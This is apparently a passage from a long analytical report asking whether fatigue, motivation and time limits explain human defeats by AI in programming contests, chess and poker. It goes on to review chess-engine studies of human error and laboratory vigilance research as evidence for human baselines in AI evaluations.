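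Conditions differed from those of 2025, partly in ways that should have helped the human contestants. The contest ran over two days, and AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) shows that nobody could submit between 22:00 and 08:00, so contestants could sleep without losing submission time. The first prize had doubled to a million yen, with another 600,000 for anyone who came first and beat the AI. But the rules on the contest page do not exclude working overnight, and a machine that kept running would have gained up to ten hours on a person who went to bed.

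The human contestants were different too. AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026) does not list Dębiak among the twelve finalists, so the system did not have to beat the previous year's winner. It did face terry_u16, the 2025 runner-up among the human contestants. Eleven of the twelve list Japan as their country, so jet lag is unlikely to explain their results. Nine said they usually sleep between six and ten hours, but they may have slept differently before the final.

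To see whether tiredness could account for the result, suppose, generously, that each finalist worked for two twelve-hour days and that tiredness wasted a third of the time. A rested contestant would have gained the equivalent of eight hours' work, or twelve if tiredness wasted half the time. Both are well short of a few more days, so on Dębiak's estimate the system would still have beaten rested people. But that estimate is one expert's guess. Progress on these problems is also uneven, since one good idea can be worth days of tuning, and a rested person may be more likely to have it.

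The algorithm final, held the next day with twelve other finalists, gives firmer numbers. Contestants had seven hours to solve five problems with exact solutions. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists problems A and B at 900 points each, C at 1,500, and D and E at 2,500 each. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five, for 8,300 points. The best human, tour1st, scored 4,300, which corresponds to A, B and D. No human solved C or E.

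Tiredness could explain this only if it stopped twelve of the world's best programmers from solving the same two problems. If each finalist had an independent 20% chance of solving C, all twelve would have failed only about 7% of the time (0.8 to the power of 12). Their real chances were therefore probably below 20%, and a night's sleep would have had to improve them enormously before any one person was likely to solve both C and E.

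The calculation is too simple in one respect, because the finalists' chances were not really independent. They all had the same seven hours and had to decide how to divide them among the problems. Like the teams in the FrontierMath competition, they were playing for points, and D was worth a thousand more than C, so some of them may have had little time left for C. The result doesn't show how many would have solved C with another day. It is much harder to believe that the best of them lost 4,000 points through fatigue alone.

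The prizes also don't guarantee that contestants are motivated. A bonus for beating the machine motivates only contestants who think they can win it. In AtCoder's *Algorithm Finalists* (2026), one contestant, ksun48, gave his aim as "Lose gracefully to LLMs", while another, ecnerwala, wrote "Win it all!" The first answer may well be a joke, and the finalists were still competing against one another.

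The contest was also hard for the system. Two hours in, it had made several failed attempts at problems D and E. It solved D after about three hours and E later, although OpenAI's Borys Minaiev told viewers that it had usually finished earlier AtCoder contests in under an hour. Its ability to keep making progress for hours is part of its advantage in a long contest, as it was for the web-searching agents on BrowseComp.

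### The informatics olympiad

A few weeks later, in August 2026, an AI system outscored the best human at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming competition for secondary-school students. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that their Nvidia system worked on the six problems during the contest. Like the contestants, it had two five-hour sessions on separate days and 50 submissions per problem, and it had no internet access. It scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the top contestant and a gold-medal threshold of 361.12. The run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it.

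The margin of 37 points is much less decisive than the one in the AtCoder algorithm final. The top contestant missed about 102 points and would have caught up by recovering a little over a third of them. Each problem consists of subtasks that earn partial credit, and one or two subtasks could be worth that much. A tired or nervous student could conceivably have lost those points.

On the other hand, the comparison already favours the human side, because it uses the best score in a field of several hundred (330 in 2025). The winner of such a field is probably both very able and having a good day. A bad day for one favourite would matter little, since another contestant could take first place. The sessions are also short, at five hours compared with AtCoder's ten, and contestants have a night's rest before the second session.

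After the competition, Ficek and colleagues ran a more general version of the system five more times. Its scores averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the worst run would have finished about three points behind the top student. The student's result is a single score from one pair of mornings or afternoons, because contestants could not retake the test. The system was ahead on average, but a single run could have lost to the student even if the student's condition had been identical.

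"The same conditions" also did not mean equal resources, as Ficek and colleagues accept. The live system used up to 760 graphics processors and generated up to 1,800 candidate programs for each problem, from which it chose 50 to submit. An equal time limit mostly constrains people, who can write only one program at a time and get tired as they work.

### Two chess matches

Older matches raise the same difficulties, with much larger prizes. In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in New York. They played six games in nine days, with one rest day after the second game and two after the fourth. The winner received $700,000 and the loser $400,000, so Kasparov had $300,000 at stake, along with a good deal of prestige.

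Kasparov won the first game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue. He resigned the second in a position that analysts soon decided he could probably have drawn, and the next three games were draws. In the sixth and last game, he made a mistake in the opening and resigned after 19 moves, in about an hour. He said afterwards that he had not been in the mood to play. An hour of play is too short to have tired him out, though he had played a full game the day before. Discouragement and pressure seem likelier explanations.

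Vladimir Kramnik, also world champion at the time, lost a six-game match to the program Deep Fritz by 4 to 2 in Bonn in 2006. The games took place on alternate days, and Kramnik was to receive $500,000 for playing and another $500,000 if he won. In the second game, in a position he could have drawn, he moved his queen and overlooked that Deep Fritz could checkmate him on the next move. A club player would normally see such a threat.

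Kramnik had finished a tense world championship match about six weeks earlier, but he said that he had felt well, had not been tired and had checked the line again and again, and that he couldn't explain the mistake. His account doesn't settle whether fatigue played a part, since how tired people feel can be a poor guide to how well they perform. Observers can easily attach a cause to a single blunder, but finding out whether tired players blunder more often requires large samples of games.

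How much weight the blunder deserves depends on what is being measured. One might reasonably set that game aside when estimating how well Kramnik could play at his best. If it had been a draw, he would have lost by 3½ to 2½. But the blunder has to count in a measure of how a world champion plays in a real match, because avoiding such mistakes is part of playing well.

Six games are in any case too few to separate close opponents. Suppose two players are exactly equal, draw half of their games and each win a quarter. Either of them would then have these chances of winning a six-game match by at least the margin shown:

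| Result | Match | Chance for an equal player |
|---|---|---|
| 3½–2½ | Deep Blue against Kasparov, 1997 | 39% |
| 4–2 | Deep Fritz against Kramnik, 2006 | 19% |
| 5½–½ | Hydra against Michael Adams, 2005 | 0.3% |

The first two results would be unsurprising between equally strong players, even if both human champions had been in perfect condition. The third, from the London match between the chess computer Hydra and Adams, the world's seventh-ranked player, would be surprising. Adams may have been tired or dispirited by the end, but only an extraordinary degree of either would explain the result. This match, though the least famous of the three, is therefore the best evidence that a machine had become the stronger player.

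### Poker with and without a reason to finish

Poker allows many more repetitions than chess because a hand takes seconds or minutes. Two studies from the winter of 2016–17 tested AI systems at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with unrestricted bets, and treated their human players very differently.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018) reports a 20-day match in a Pittsburgh casino between their system, Libratus, and four professionals who specialised in this form of the game. The professionals shared $200,000 according to how well they did. In *DeepStack* (2017), Matej Moravčík, Martin Schmid and colleagues describe a test against 33 volunteers recruited through the International Federation of Poker. They asked each volunteer to play 3,000 hands over four weeks and promised the best three 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian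 dollars.

| | Libratus | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | 4 specialists | 33 volunteers |
| Hands played | 120,000 | 44,852 |
| Players who finished | 4 | 11 |
| Machine's average lead, in big blinds per 100 hands | 14.7 | 49.2 |

DeepStack won more than three times as fast as Libratus, but this doesn't show that it was the stronger system, because its opponents were less specialised and most of them had little to play for. A volunteer who had fallen behind after 500 hands had almost no chance of a prize, and so no financial reason to concentrate or to play the remaining 2,500. Two thirds of the volunteers never finished. Someone who folds every hand loses 75 big blinds per 100 hands, a big blind being the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand. The volunteers as a group lost about two thirds as quickly.

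Moravčík and colleagues also analysed the eleven players who finished. DeepStack was ahead of all of them, and in ten cases the lead was statistically significant after a correction that removes much of the luck. The quitters are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. However, the finishers were not a random sample, because people who were doing well or enjoyed the game had more reason to stay. Even they could have stopped trying hard once the prizes were out of reach.

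The professionals who played Libratus had a better reason to try but a far more tiring schedule. Each played 30,000 hands, or 1,500 a day for 20 days, and they reviewed each day's play together in the evenings. The organisers reduced the role of luck by dealing the same cards twice with the seats reversed, so that when one professional held a good hand against Libratus, Libratus held it against a colleague. This did not correct for fatigue, which affects the professionals in both copies of the hand.

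A decline in the human results over the 20 days would be weak evidence of fatigue. Libratus repaired weaknesses overnight that its opponents had found, so worsening human results could mean that the people were getting tired or that the machine was getting better. A control group playing an unchanging version of Libratus could have separated these effects.

The size of Libratus's lead makes up for some of this. According to Moravčík and colleagues, professionals consider five big blinds per 100 hands a large margin, and Libratus won at almost three times that rate. All four specialists lost to it individually. Fatigue could explain the whole lead only if it had lowered their results, on average, by about three times the margin professionals consider large.

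### Margins and repeated results

A single contest can give a misleading picture of an agent's ability, even if the agent clearly wins against a large field. In December 2025, an agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI came first in a four-hour AtCoder contest against 804 people. It had entered earlier contests without winning any, and its overall rating was equivalent to 66th place among active human contestants. Anyone judging the agent by one contest could have overrated it from the December win or underrated it from a weaker result. This variation is unrelated to fatigue and needs to be accounted for before a result is treated as evidence for or against an effect of fatigue.

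AtCoder's heuristic contests last from four hours to two weeks, and Yoichi Iwata, who oversees them, observed that the agent tended to rank highly in the short ones in particular. If people lost mainly because they got tired, the agent should have done relatively better in longer contests. But longer contests also give people more time to think and sleep, so the pattern doesn't prove that fatigue is unimportant. It suggests that in these contests people gained more from extra time than they lost to fatigue.

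By the end of summer 2026, machines had beaten the best human contestants in both AtCoder finals and at the IOI. The three contests had different participants and schedules, and two companies had built the winning systems. One person's bad night can't explain all three results, and the wide margins at AtCoder make it implausible that fatigue among the contestants generally does. But all three contests had time limits, so repeating them would not show what the same people could have solved without one.

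## Chess games scored by computer

Each of the contests above produced one result per contestant, but a game of chess produces about forty decisions per player. A computer can grade nearly all of them, because chess programs are now far stronger than any person. The program Stockfish is rated about 3,500, while the highest rating a human has reached is 2,882. On the Elo scale, which chess federations use, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91% of the points. Chess clocks record how long players think, and tournaments differ in their prizes, time limits and number of games per day. Researchers can therefore compare the same people under different conditions, although nobody assigned those conditions at random.

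Tournament players also compete for ratings and prize money, so their bad moves are less likely to come from indifference, which is a constant worry with paid test-takers.

### Centipawn loss and blunder rate

Engines evaluate positions in pawns. An evaluation of +1.00 for a player means an advantage worth about one extra pawn, and a centipawn is a hundredth of that. Centipawn loss is the evaluation after the engine's preferred move minus the evaluation after the move the player actually made. Here are five moves, with all evaluations in centipawns from the player's point of view:

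| Move | After the best move | After the move played | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| 2 | +18 | +14 | 4 |
| 3 | −95 | −114 | 19 |
| 4 | −13 | −109 | 96 |
| 5 | −105 | −105 | 0 |

The third move is an example from *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020), and the fourth is from *Cognitive Performance in the Home Office* (Künn, Seel and Zegners, 2020). The other three are hypothetical. The losses add up to 119, so the average centipawn loss is 23.8, and one move accounts for four fifths of the total.

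A blunder rate is the share of moves that lose at least a set amount. The rate here is one in five if that amount is 50 centipawns and zero if it is 100. Blunder rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies define a blunder the same way.

Averages can also mislead because engines give a forced checkmate a very large value. In the games that Künn and colleagues analysed, most of which involved world-class players, the average error was almost two pawns and the largest was 327, far more than all the pieces on the board are worth. To limit the influence of such cases, researchers often take the logarithm of the error or count only how often errors occur. They also leave out roughly the first 15 moves, which players tend to know by heart.

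### Separating fatigue from time pressure

Players get more tired as a game goes on, but they also run short of time, so a rise in errors late in the game could come from either. Strittmatter and colleagues tried to separate the two effects using 106,391 moves from 1,982 games. All the players were rated at least 2,500, which is grandmaster standard, and each had at least two hours of thinking time.

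To allow for the difficulty of each position, Strittmatter and colleagues had a weakened engine, rated around 2,700, choose a move in every position the players had faced. A much stronger engine then graded both moves. Because the weakened engine doesn't get tired, its errors give an idea of how hard the position was. The human's move was as good as the weakened engine's in 60% of cases, better in 17.5% and worse in 22.3%.

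The main outcome is +1 when the human's move was better than the weakened engine's, −1 when it was worse and 0 when they were equally good. A negative coefficient therefore means worse human play. The estimates below compare moves by the same player in the same game, and are in percentage points:

| Change | Moves better than the engine's | Moves worse than the engine's | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
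| One more hour left on the clock | +3.9 | −2.5 | +6.4 |
| Ten more moves already played | −1.8 | −0.1 | −1.6 |

(The second row is off by 0.1 because of rounding.) By this measure, having played 40 more moves harms a player about as much as having an hour less to think.

The study uses the number of previous moves as a proxy for fatigue. As a game went on, players found fewer moves that were better than the engine's, but they did not make significantly more that were worse. The estimates therefore show fewer deviations from the engine's standard, with nearly all of the reduction in good ones, although Strittmatter and colleagues write at one point that fatigue makes deviations more frequent.

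The result for bad moves also depends on which positions are included and how fatigue is measured. When Strittmatter and colleagues left out positions that the engine evaluated as exactly equal, ten more moves raised the share of bad moves by 0.9 points. This makes sense, because many moves are equally good in a drawn position, so even an exhausted player can avoid mistakes. But when they used hours of play instead of the number of moves, each additional hour lowered the share of bad moves by 0.9 points and the share of good ones by 3.6. The net effect was negative in every version, so the overall decline is more believable than any claim about late blunders.

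Fatigue may still not explain all of the change. An engine that always looks the same number of moves ahead could be stronger or weaker relative to people in endgames than earlier in the game, and this would appear in the analysis as a change in the people. Players also moved about eight seconds faster for every ten moves already played, after adjusting for the time left and the complexity of the position. They could have been tired and less willing to think, or the moves could have been easier to find.

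Time controls give a cleaner test of time pressure. *Indoor Air Quality and Strategic Decision Making* (Künn, Palacios and Pestel, 2023) studied tournaments in which players had 110 minutes for their first 40 moves, lost if they ran out, and received another 15 minutes once they completed those moves. The share of moves with serious errors peaked at move 40. Players are no better rested at move 41 than at move 40, so the peak must come mainly from time pressure. Among the grandmasters, too, the share of bad moves was 2.3 points higher and the share of good moves 1.8 points lower in the last ten moves before the time control than in other moves.

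Comparisons of fast and slow games support the same conclusion. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) used an engine to count blunders by the same 23 grandmasters in both, and found about five per thousand moves in slow games and about seven in rapid ones. Rapid games take much less time, so if hours at the board were the main cause of blunders, the slow games should have had the higher rate. The grandmasters did not blunder significantly more in rapid games played blindfold, with the position held in memory, than in ordinary rapid games, though the gap was substantial in games from later years. Chabris and Hearst were studying whether experts rely more on calculation or on recognising patterns, and Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* replied to them on that question, but the effect of speed on blunders doesn't depend on the answer.

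### Difficulty, skill and time

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a stricter definition of a blunder, counting only moves that turn a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They studied positions with no more than six pieces, including kings and pawns, where computers can look up the result of perfect play in a database called a tablebase. They collected 24.6 million decisions in such positions from amateur games on an internet chess server and 880,000 from tournament games between very strong players.

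Their measure of difficulty is β, the share of legal moves that are blunders. Suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. The chance of a blunder is then

β / (c − (c − 1)β)

This formula fits the data quite well when c is about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. If nine out of ten legal moves are blunders, it gives a blunder rate of 38% for the amateurs and 8% for the tournament players. If only three out of ten are, the amateurs' rate falls to 3%, below the 8% for the much stronger tournament players in the more dangerous position. In the actual games, too, players rated 2,700 blundered more often when 90% of the moves were blunders than players rated 1,200 did when 30% were.

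Anderson and colleagues then trained a program to pick out the blunders in a sample of amateur moves. Half the moves were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 75% of the time when given information about the position's difficulty, 55% when given only the players' ratings, and 53% when given only the time left on the clock. Adding ratings and time to the information about difficulty did not help. When they compared decisions made in the same position, accuracy rose to 62% with ratings but only to 54% with time left.

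These results are about single moves. Over a whole game, small advantages add up, so a player rated 1,800 will almost always beat one rated 1,200. Time pressure also mattered in these three-minute games, where the blunder rate was nearly flat until roughly the last ten seconds and then rose sharply.

The study doesn't measure fatigue, but it shows how easily researchers could misjudge it. If the positions late in a session are slightly more or less dangerous than the early ones, the difference can hide a change in the players or look like one.

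### Why slower moves contain more blunders

Anderson and colleagues found that people played worse when they took longer over a move, even among players who had the same position in front of them. This is probably because players decide how long to think. Those who see the right move play it, while the others keep looking, often without success. A long think is therefore a sign that the player finds the position hard.

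Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, found the same pattern in more than 215,000 moves by professionals. In slow games, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 1.8-percentage-point lower chance of playing the engine's first choice, after adjusting for the time left, the complexity of the position and the gap between the best and second-best moves. They also compared moves at the same stage of the game, which removes the average effect of fatigue. Move quality fell steadily from the fastest tenth of moves to the slowest, so the pattern doesn't come only from obvious moves that players make instantly.

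By contrast, players with more time left on the clock played better. For a given time spent on the move, an extra hour in reserve raised the chance of playing the best move by about 4.8 percentage points. The two findings are compatible because time in reserve lets players think when they need to, while the time they spend on a move depends on how much trouble they are having.

Players would not necessarily improve by hurrying. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a placebo-controlled study by Franke and colleagues in which amateurs who had taken supposedly performance-enhancing drugs thought for considerably longer in the middle game. They seem to have played better as a result, presumably because they noticed more good moves. There is no such direct evidence for elite players, but extra thought may well help people when something outside the position causes it.

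### Playing from home

In spring 2020, the pandemic moved elite chess online. Künn and colleagues compared an online tournament, in which eight of the world's best players competed for a $250,000 prize fund, with the world rapid championships of 2015 to 2019. Players had 15 minutes per game plus ten seconds per move in both settings, and arbiters watched the online players by webcam. The sample was 27,267 moves from 441 games.

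The share of moves that were errors was 2.1 percentage points higher online than in person, a difference that could easily be chance. The errors were also 16.8% larger online, which is unlikely to be chance. However, only seven people played in both settings, as IZA World of Labor's *Cognitive performance in the home office* points out. It suggests that the players missed the competitive atmosphere of sitting opposite someone at a real board. If so, they were less motivated online even though the prize money was roughly the same. The pandemic, an unfamiliar screen and distractions at home are also possible causes.

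Künn and colleagues convert the larger errors into a loss of 219 rating points, roughly the gap between the world's top player and someone ranked about hundredth. They warn that the true loss is probably smaller. The conversion divides the 16.8% increase in error size by the estimated effect of one rating point on error size (0.077%), and that estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval implied by its p-value is consistent with a loss of anywhere from about 120 rating points to more than 1,000. A later version of the analysis put the loss at around 130 points and found that it shrank over time, which suggests that players adapted.

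Other conversions need the same caution. In a version of the grandmaster analysis that compares different players, the net measure is 2.0 percentage points better for each 100 rating points and 1.3 points worse for every ten additional moves. Ten moves of "fatigue" would therefore equal 65 rating points, and forty moves 260. But ratings explain little about single moves, as Anderson and colleagues found, partly because strong players face strong opponents who set them harder problems. A small change in move quality can therefore look like a huge change in rating. Comparing the error rates themselves is safer.

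### Bad air on Monday evenings

The tournaments with the peak at move 40 took place on Monday evenings in a church hall in western Germany. Künn and colleagues put air sensors in the hall and graded almost 30,000 moves by 121 players, mostly amateurs, whose average age was 53. The players made serious errors on 8% of their moves. An increase of 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air (about three quarters of a standard deviation) raised that rate by 2.1 percentage points, or roughly a quarter. Between moves 31 and 40, when time was short, the same increase in particles raised the error rate by 3.2 points.

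The study concerns airborne particles rather than fatigue, but it shows that an ordinary feature of a room can noticeably affect people who are trying hard. The time limit seems to have made the effect worse. The extra errors just before the time control were concentrated among players facing a stronger opponent, and players facing a weaker one showed no clear effect.

The evidence is weaker than the number of moves suggests, because everyone in the hall breathed much the same air. There were only 21 playing days, and after adjusting for year, round, temperature, humidity, noise and carbon dioxide, only about seven days' worth of independent variation remains for estimating the effect of particles. In a second analysis, which used outdoor pollution and games from Germany's top league between 2003 and 2019, players also made more serious errors on polluted days, especially before the time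 control. The exact size of the effect is not settled, but the German games give some support to its direction.

### Several games a day, time of day and decisive games

Rapid tournaments fit several games into one day, so they should be a good place to look for fatigue. In the data on online and in-person play, some moves came from a player's fifth game of the day. Künn and colleagues controlled for the number of games a player had already played that day. Each earlier game was associated with a 0.4 percentage point increase in the share of moves that were errors and with errors that were about 2% larger, but neither association was statistically significant.

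That is weak evidence for fatigue. The estimate implies that errors are about 8% larger after four earlier games, with a rough 95% interval from 3% smaller to 21% larger. The data are compatible with no effect or with one as large as the effect of playing online.

Time of day seems to change how people play more than how well they do. María Juliana Leone and colleagues (2017) found that players on an internet chess server moved more slowly and accurately in the morning, and faster but less accurately later in the day. Their overall results hardly changed, because in fast chess the time they saved roughly made up for the accuracy they lost. A test that counts only correct answers would have shown a decline. The players also chose when to log on, so their evening games may be a poor guide to how people perform when they have to work late.

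Some evidence on stakes comes from matches between two players. Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2016) studied matches with an even number of games, in which the players alternate colours and a random draw decides who has White first. White has an advantage in each game, but these advantages should cancel out over the match. Yet the player who started with White won about 60% of the time. They attribute this to the psychological burden of falling behind early. Since the order is random, ability and preparation can't easily explain it. It is harder to tell from match results whether the player behind gets worse or the one ahead gets better.

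Using move-by-move data, Strittmatter and colleagues found that grandmasters played better relative to the weakened engine when their position was worse by more than half a pawn, and played worse when they were ahead. Players with an advantage may relax, or they may choose a safe move over the best one. The finding about players who were behind is fragile, because it reverses when the analysis compares different games instead of moves within a game, or when it accounts for the size of errors.

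Last-round games are harder still to interpret. A tournament leader may need only a draw to win the title, so a dull, accurate game could reflect good planning, nerves or tiredness. The opponent may have to take risks for any chance of a prize, which raises the error count on both sides. Higher stakes change what players are trying to achieve as well as how hard they try, so engine grades from these games do not measure the effect of pressure alone. Laboratory studies of choking under pressure can change the stakes while keeping the task the same.

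### A match that lasted five months

The best-known story about stamina in chess is the world championship match that began in Moscow in September 1984 between Anatoly Karpov, the 33-year-old champion, and Garry Kasparov, who was 21. The first player to win six games would win the match. Draws did not count, and there was no limit on the number of games.

Karpov won four of the first nine games and drew the others. After 17 more draws, he won game 27 and needed one more win to take the match. Kasparov won game 32, and after another 14 draws he won games 47 and 48. On 15 February 1985, the president of the international chess federation, Florencio Campomanes, stopped the match without a result, citing the players' exhaustion. Both players said they would have preferred to continue. Karpov led by five wins to three, with 40 draws, and had reportedly lost about 10 kilograms.

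Karpov won five games and his opponent won three, and all of Karpov's wins came first. Five wins and three losses can occur in 56 different orders, so if the players' chances had stayed the same throughout, this order would have had a probability of just under 2%. That figure is only a rough guide, because people noticed the pattern first and would have found other patterns striking too. Still, something probably changed during the match, and Karpov, the older player, may have run out of stamina.

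Kasparov may simply have improved. He had months of practice against the best player in the world, at an age when players often still improve quickly, and he could study how Karpov had beaten him. The poker match against Libratus raised the same question, but in chess, engine grades could help to separate the explanations. In positions of similar difficulty, centipawn loss should have risen for Karpov if he tired and fallen for Kasparov if he improved.

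The rematch is some evidence that Kasparov had improved. It began in September 1985, after more than six months' rest, and Kasparov won 13 to 11 under a 24-game limit. If exhaustion alone had caused Karpov's decline, one would have expected him to regain his earlier superiority. Fatigue may still have kept Karpov from the sixth win he needed in the first match. A single match can't show how much fatigue mattered, and the federation's decision to stop it shows only that officials believed the players were exhausted.

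### Do grandmasters burn 6,000 calories a day?

Accounts of Karpov's weight loss often include a claim about energy use that the arithmetic doesn't support. In 2019, the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky told ESPN that a chess player can burn up to 6,000 kilocalories a day during a tournament, which would make chess a feat of physical endurance.

If a player uses 2,500 kilocalories on an ordinary day, they would have to burn almost 600 extra per hour during a six-hour game to reach 6,000. That is roughly what a man of average weight burns by running. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, or some 15 kilocalories an hour, and hard thinking raises this by only a few per cent, which is less than one kilocalorie an hour. Muscles would have to use most of the rest, but they do little work while a player is sitting.

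ESPN also reported that a heart-rate monitor estimated that the grandmaster Mikhail Antipov burned 560 kilocalories in two hours. Six hours at that rate, plus 18 ordinary hours, would total about 3,600 kilocalories, still far below 6,000. Even this total is probably too high, because such monitors estimate energy use from heart rate using a relationship that holds for exercise, and stress can raise the heart rate without the muscles doing much work.

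The weight loss does not require burning an enormous amount of energy, either. Ten kilograms of body fat store about 77,000 kilocalories, which works out to a shortfall of about 490 a day over the 158 days of the match. An anxious man could easily reach that by skipping a meal each day. Players can be mentally exhausted without having burned much energy, so the failure of the calorie claim is not evidence that stamina is unimportant.

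### Easier positions, early draws and late rounds

Tired players can make their positions easier by exchanging pieces and avoiding complications, so they may blunder less often even though their judgement is worse. Suppose a fresh grandmaster has a c of 100 and faces a position in which 90% of legal moves are blunders. The formula for blunders gives a rate of 8.3%. If fatigue halves c to 50, the rate in the same position rises to 15.3%. But if the tired grandmaster has steered the game to a position in which only 60% of legal moves are blunders, the rate is 2.9%.

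Adjusting for difficulty fixes part of this problem, since it compares the tired player with an engine in the easier position. It doesn't account for what the player lost by avoiding a harder but more promising position. If simplifying gave away some advantage, the score for that move will reflect the loss. But if the engine rates two moves as equal, choosing the simpler one doesn't lower the player's score, even when the other would have given the opponent far more trouble.

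Players can also end a game early, usually by agreeing to a draw whenever they like. In Strittmatter and colleagues' sample, 57% of games were draws. A player who is exhausted at move 35 and agrees to a draw contributes no later moves, so late moves come disproportionately from people who were fit to continue or had no choice. Comparing moves within the same game doesn't recover the missing ones. The missing moves resemble the censored attempts in AI evaluations, except that an agreed draw earns half a point and giving up on a test usually earns nothing.

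Games also end early because someone has blundered, which leaves fewer error-prone players among the late moves. When Künn and colleagues kept only games that lasted at least 40 moves, the estimated effect of polluted air became slightly larger, so early finishes had not created it. This doesn't show that early finishes are harmless in studies of fatigue, because air pollution, unlike fatigue, is invisible to players and doesn't usually lead them to end a game.

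Only winners reach the late rounds of a knockout tournament, and they are likely to be stronger, in better form or less tired than the players who were eliminated. In the Swiss system, which the rapid championships use, everyone can keep playing but winners meet other winners, so a player's errors may increase in later rounds because the opponents are better. Comparing each player with their own earlier games removes differences in average ability, but not the effects of changing opponents or of practice gained in the meantime.

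### From the chessboard to AI evaluations

The importance of difficulty is probably the chess finding that best applies to human baselines for AI. If people do the hard questions last, a baseline can fall even if they aren't tired. It can also stay level while their ability to solve any given question declines, if they can choose easier questions when they get tired. The contractors who could leave a hard METR task for another one had a similar choice. Chess research suggests that comparing people on identical tasks matters more than asking more about how tired they feel.

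The result on slow moves should also apply wherever people set their own pace. An expert who spends three hours on a task and gets it wrong may have struggled from the start, so the long time doesn't prove that the expert got tired. A shorter limit could still have done harm, because the grandmasters' results suggest that people benefit from having time in reserve, even though the moves they use it on are often their worst.

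Late in a game, the drop in players' good moves is clearer than the rise in their bad ones. Applying this finding to other expert work is more speculative. If it holds there, fatigue would lower scores most on open-ended problems that reward an unusually good idea, and less on routine tasks where people mainly have to avoid mistakes. But the weakened engine is an odd yardstick, and an evaluator would need direct evidence before correcting a baseline this way.

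The sizes of the effects are less likely to apply to other people and tasks. Tournament players have practised concentrating for hours, and those who can't do it have little reason to keep competing. The performance of crowdworkers and newly hired contractors may decline faster. The online result raises a reasonable doubt about testing people at home, but it comes from seven elite players in the first weeks of a pandemic, so it can't be used to correct the scores of programmers or accountants. Ordinary games are also shorter than the longest tasks in AI evaluations. The average game in the grandmaster sample lasted 3.3 hours and the longest about eight, whereas some of METR's tasks take a person most of a working week.

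## Laboratory experiments on attention and long tests

Laboratory researchers can randomly assign people to long or short tasks, which nobody did for the chess players. They can also control how often a signal appears and the penalty for a mistake. Most of their research on time on task concerns monitoring, in which people wait for something that rarely happens. Less of it concerns long mental tests, where the results look quite different. People do both kinds of work in AI evaluations.

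### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* (1993) describes them as extensively trained and obviously motivated, but they missed more and more signals as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test as monotonous as the real work. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface, one step every second. Participants had to report when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements.

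In a two-hour watch, detections fell by about 10% after the first half hour and more slowly after that. If this means ten percentage points, it is about two more misses out of the 18 signals in a half hour. In later studies of this decline, called the vigilance decrement, it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. These curves are group averages, and individuals rarely follow them closely, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*.

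Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored performance fully. In another condition, participants waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made their performance worse overall, but it improved sharply once the call came, so at least part of the decline was reversible without rest. The encouragement itself may not have helped, since Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, count the call as an interruption and report that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

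### Sensitivity and response criterion

People can miss a signal because they can't tell it from the background, or because they noticed something but weren't sure enough to report it. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the hit rate (the share of signals a person reports) and F the false-alarm rate (the share of non-signals the person reports as signals). Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

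The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the person can tell signals from non-signals. The response criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person wants before reporting a signal. It is zero for someone with no leaning either way and positive for someone reluctant to report. The formulas assume that the evidence for signals and for non-signals follows two normal curves of equal width.

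Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 AI-written answers in the morning and 1,000 in the afternoon, and 100 in each batch contain a serious error:

| | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found, out of 100 | 84 | 69 |
| Sound answers wrongly flagged, out of 900 | 143 | 60 |
| z(H) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| z(F) | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | 0.5 |
| All decisions correct | 84% | 91% |

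The reviewer finds 15 fewer errors in the afternoon but can tell good answers from bad ones exactly as well as before. Overall accuracy rises because most answers are sound and the reviewer now wrongly flags fewer of them. An evaluator would think the reviewer had improved if they reported only accuracy, but was tired if they reported only errors found.

Stakes also affect the criterion. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, gives the best setting for someone who knows how rare signals are and what each outcome is worth:

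β = [P(no signal) / P(signal)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

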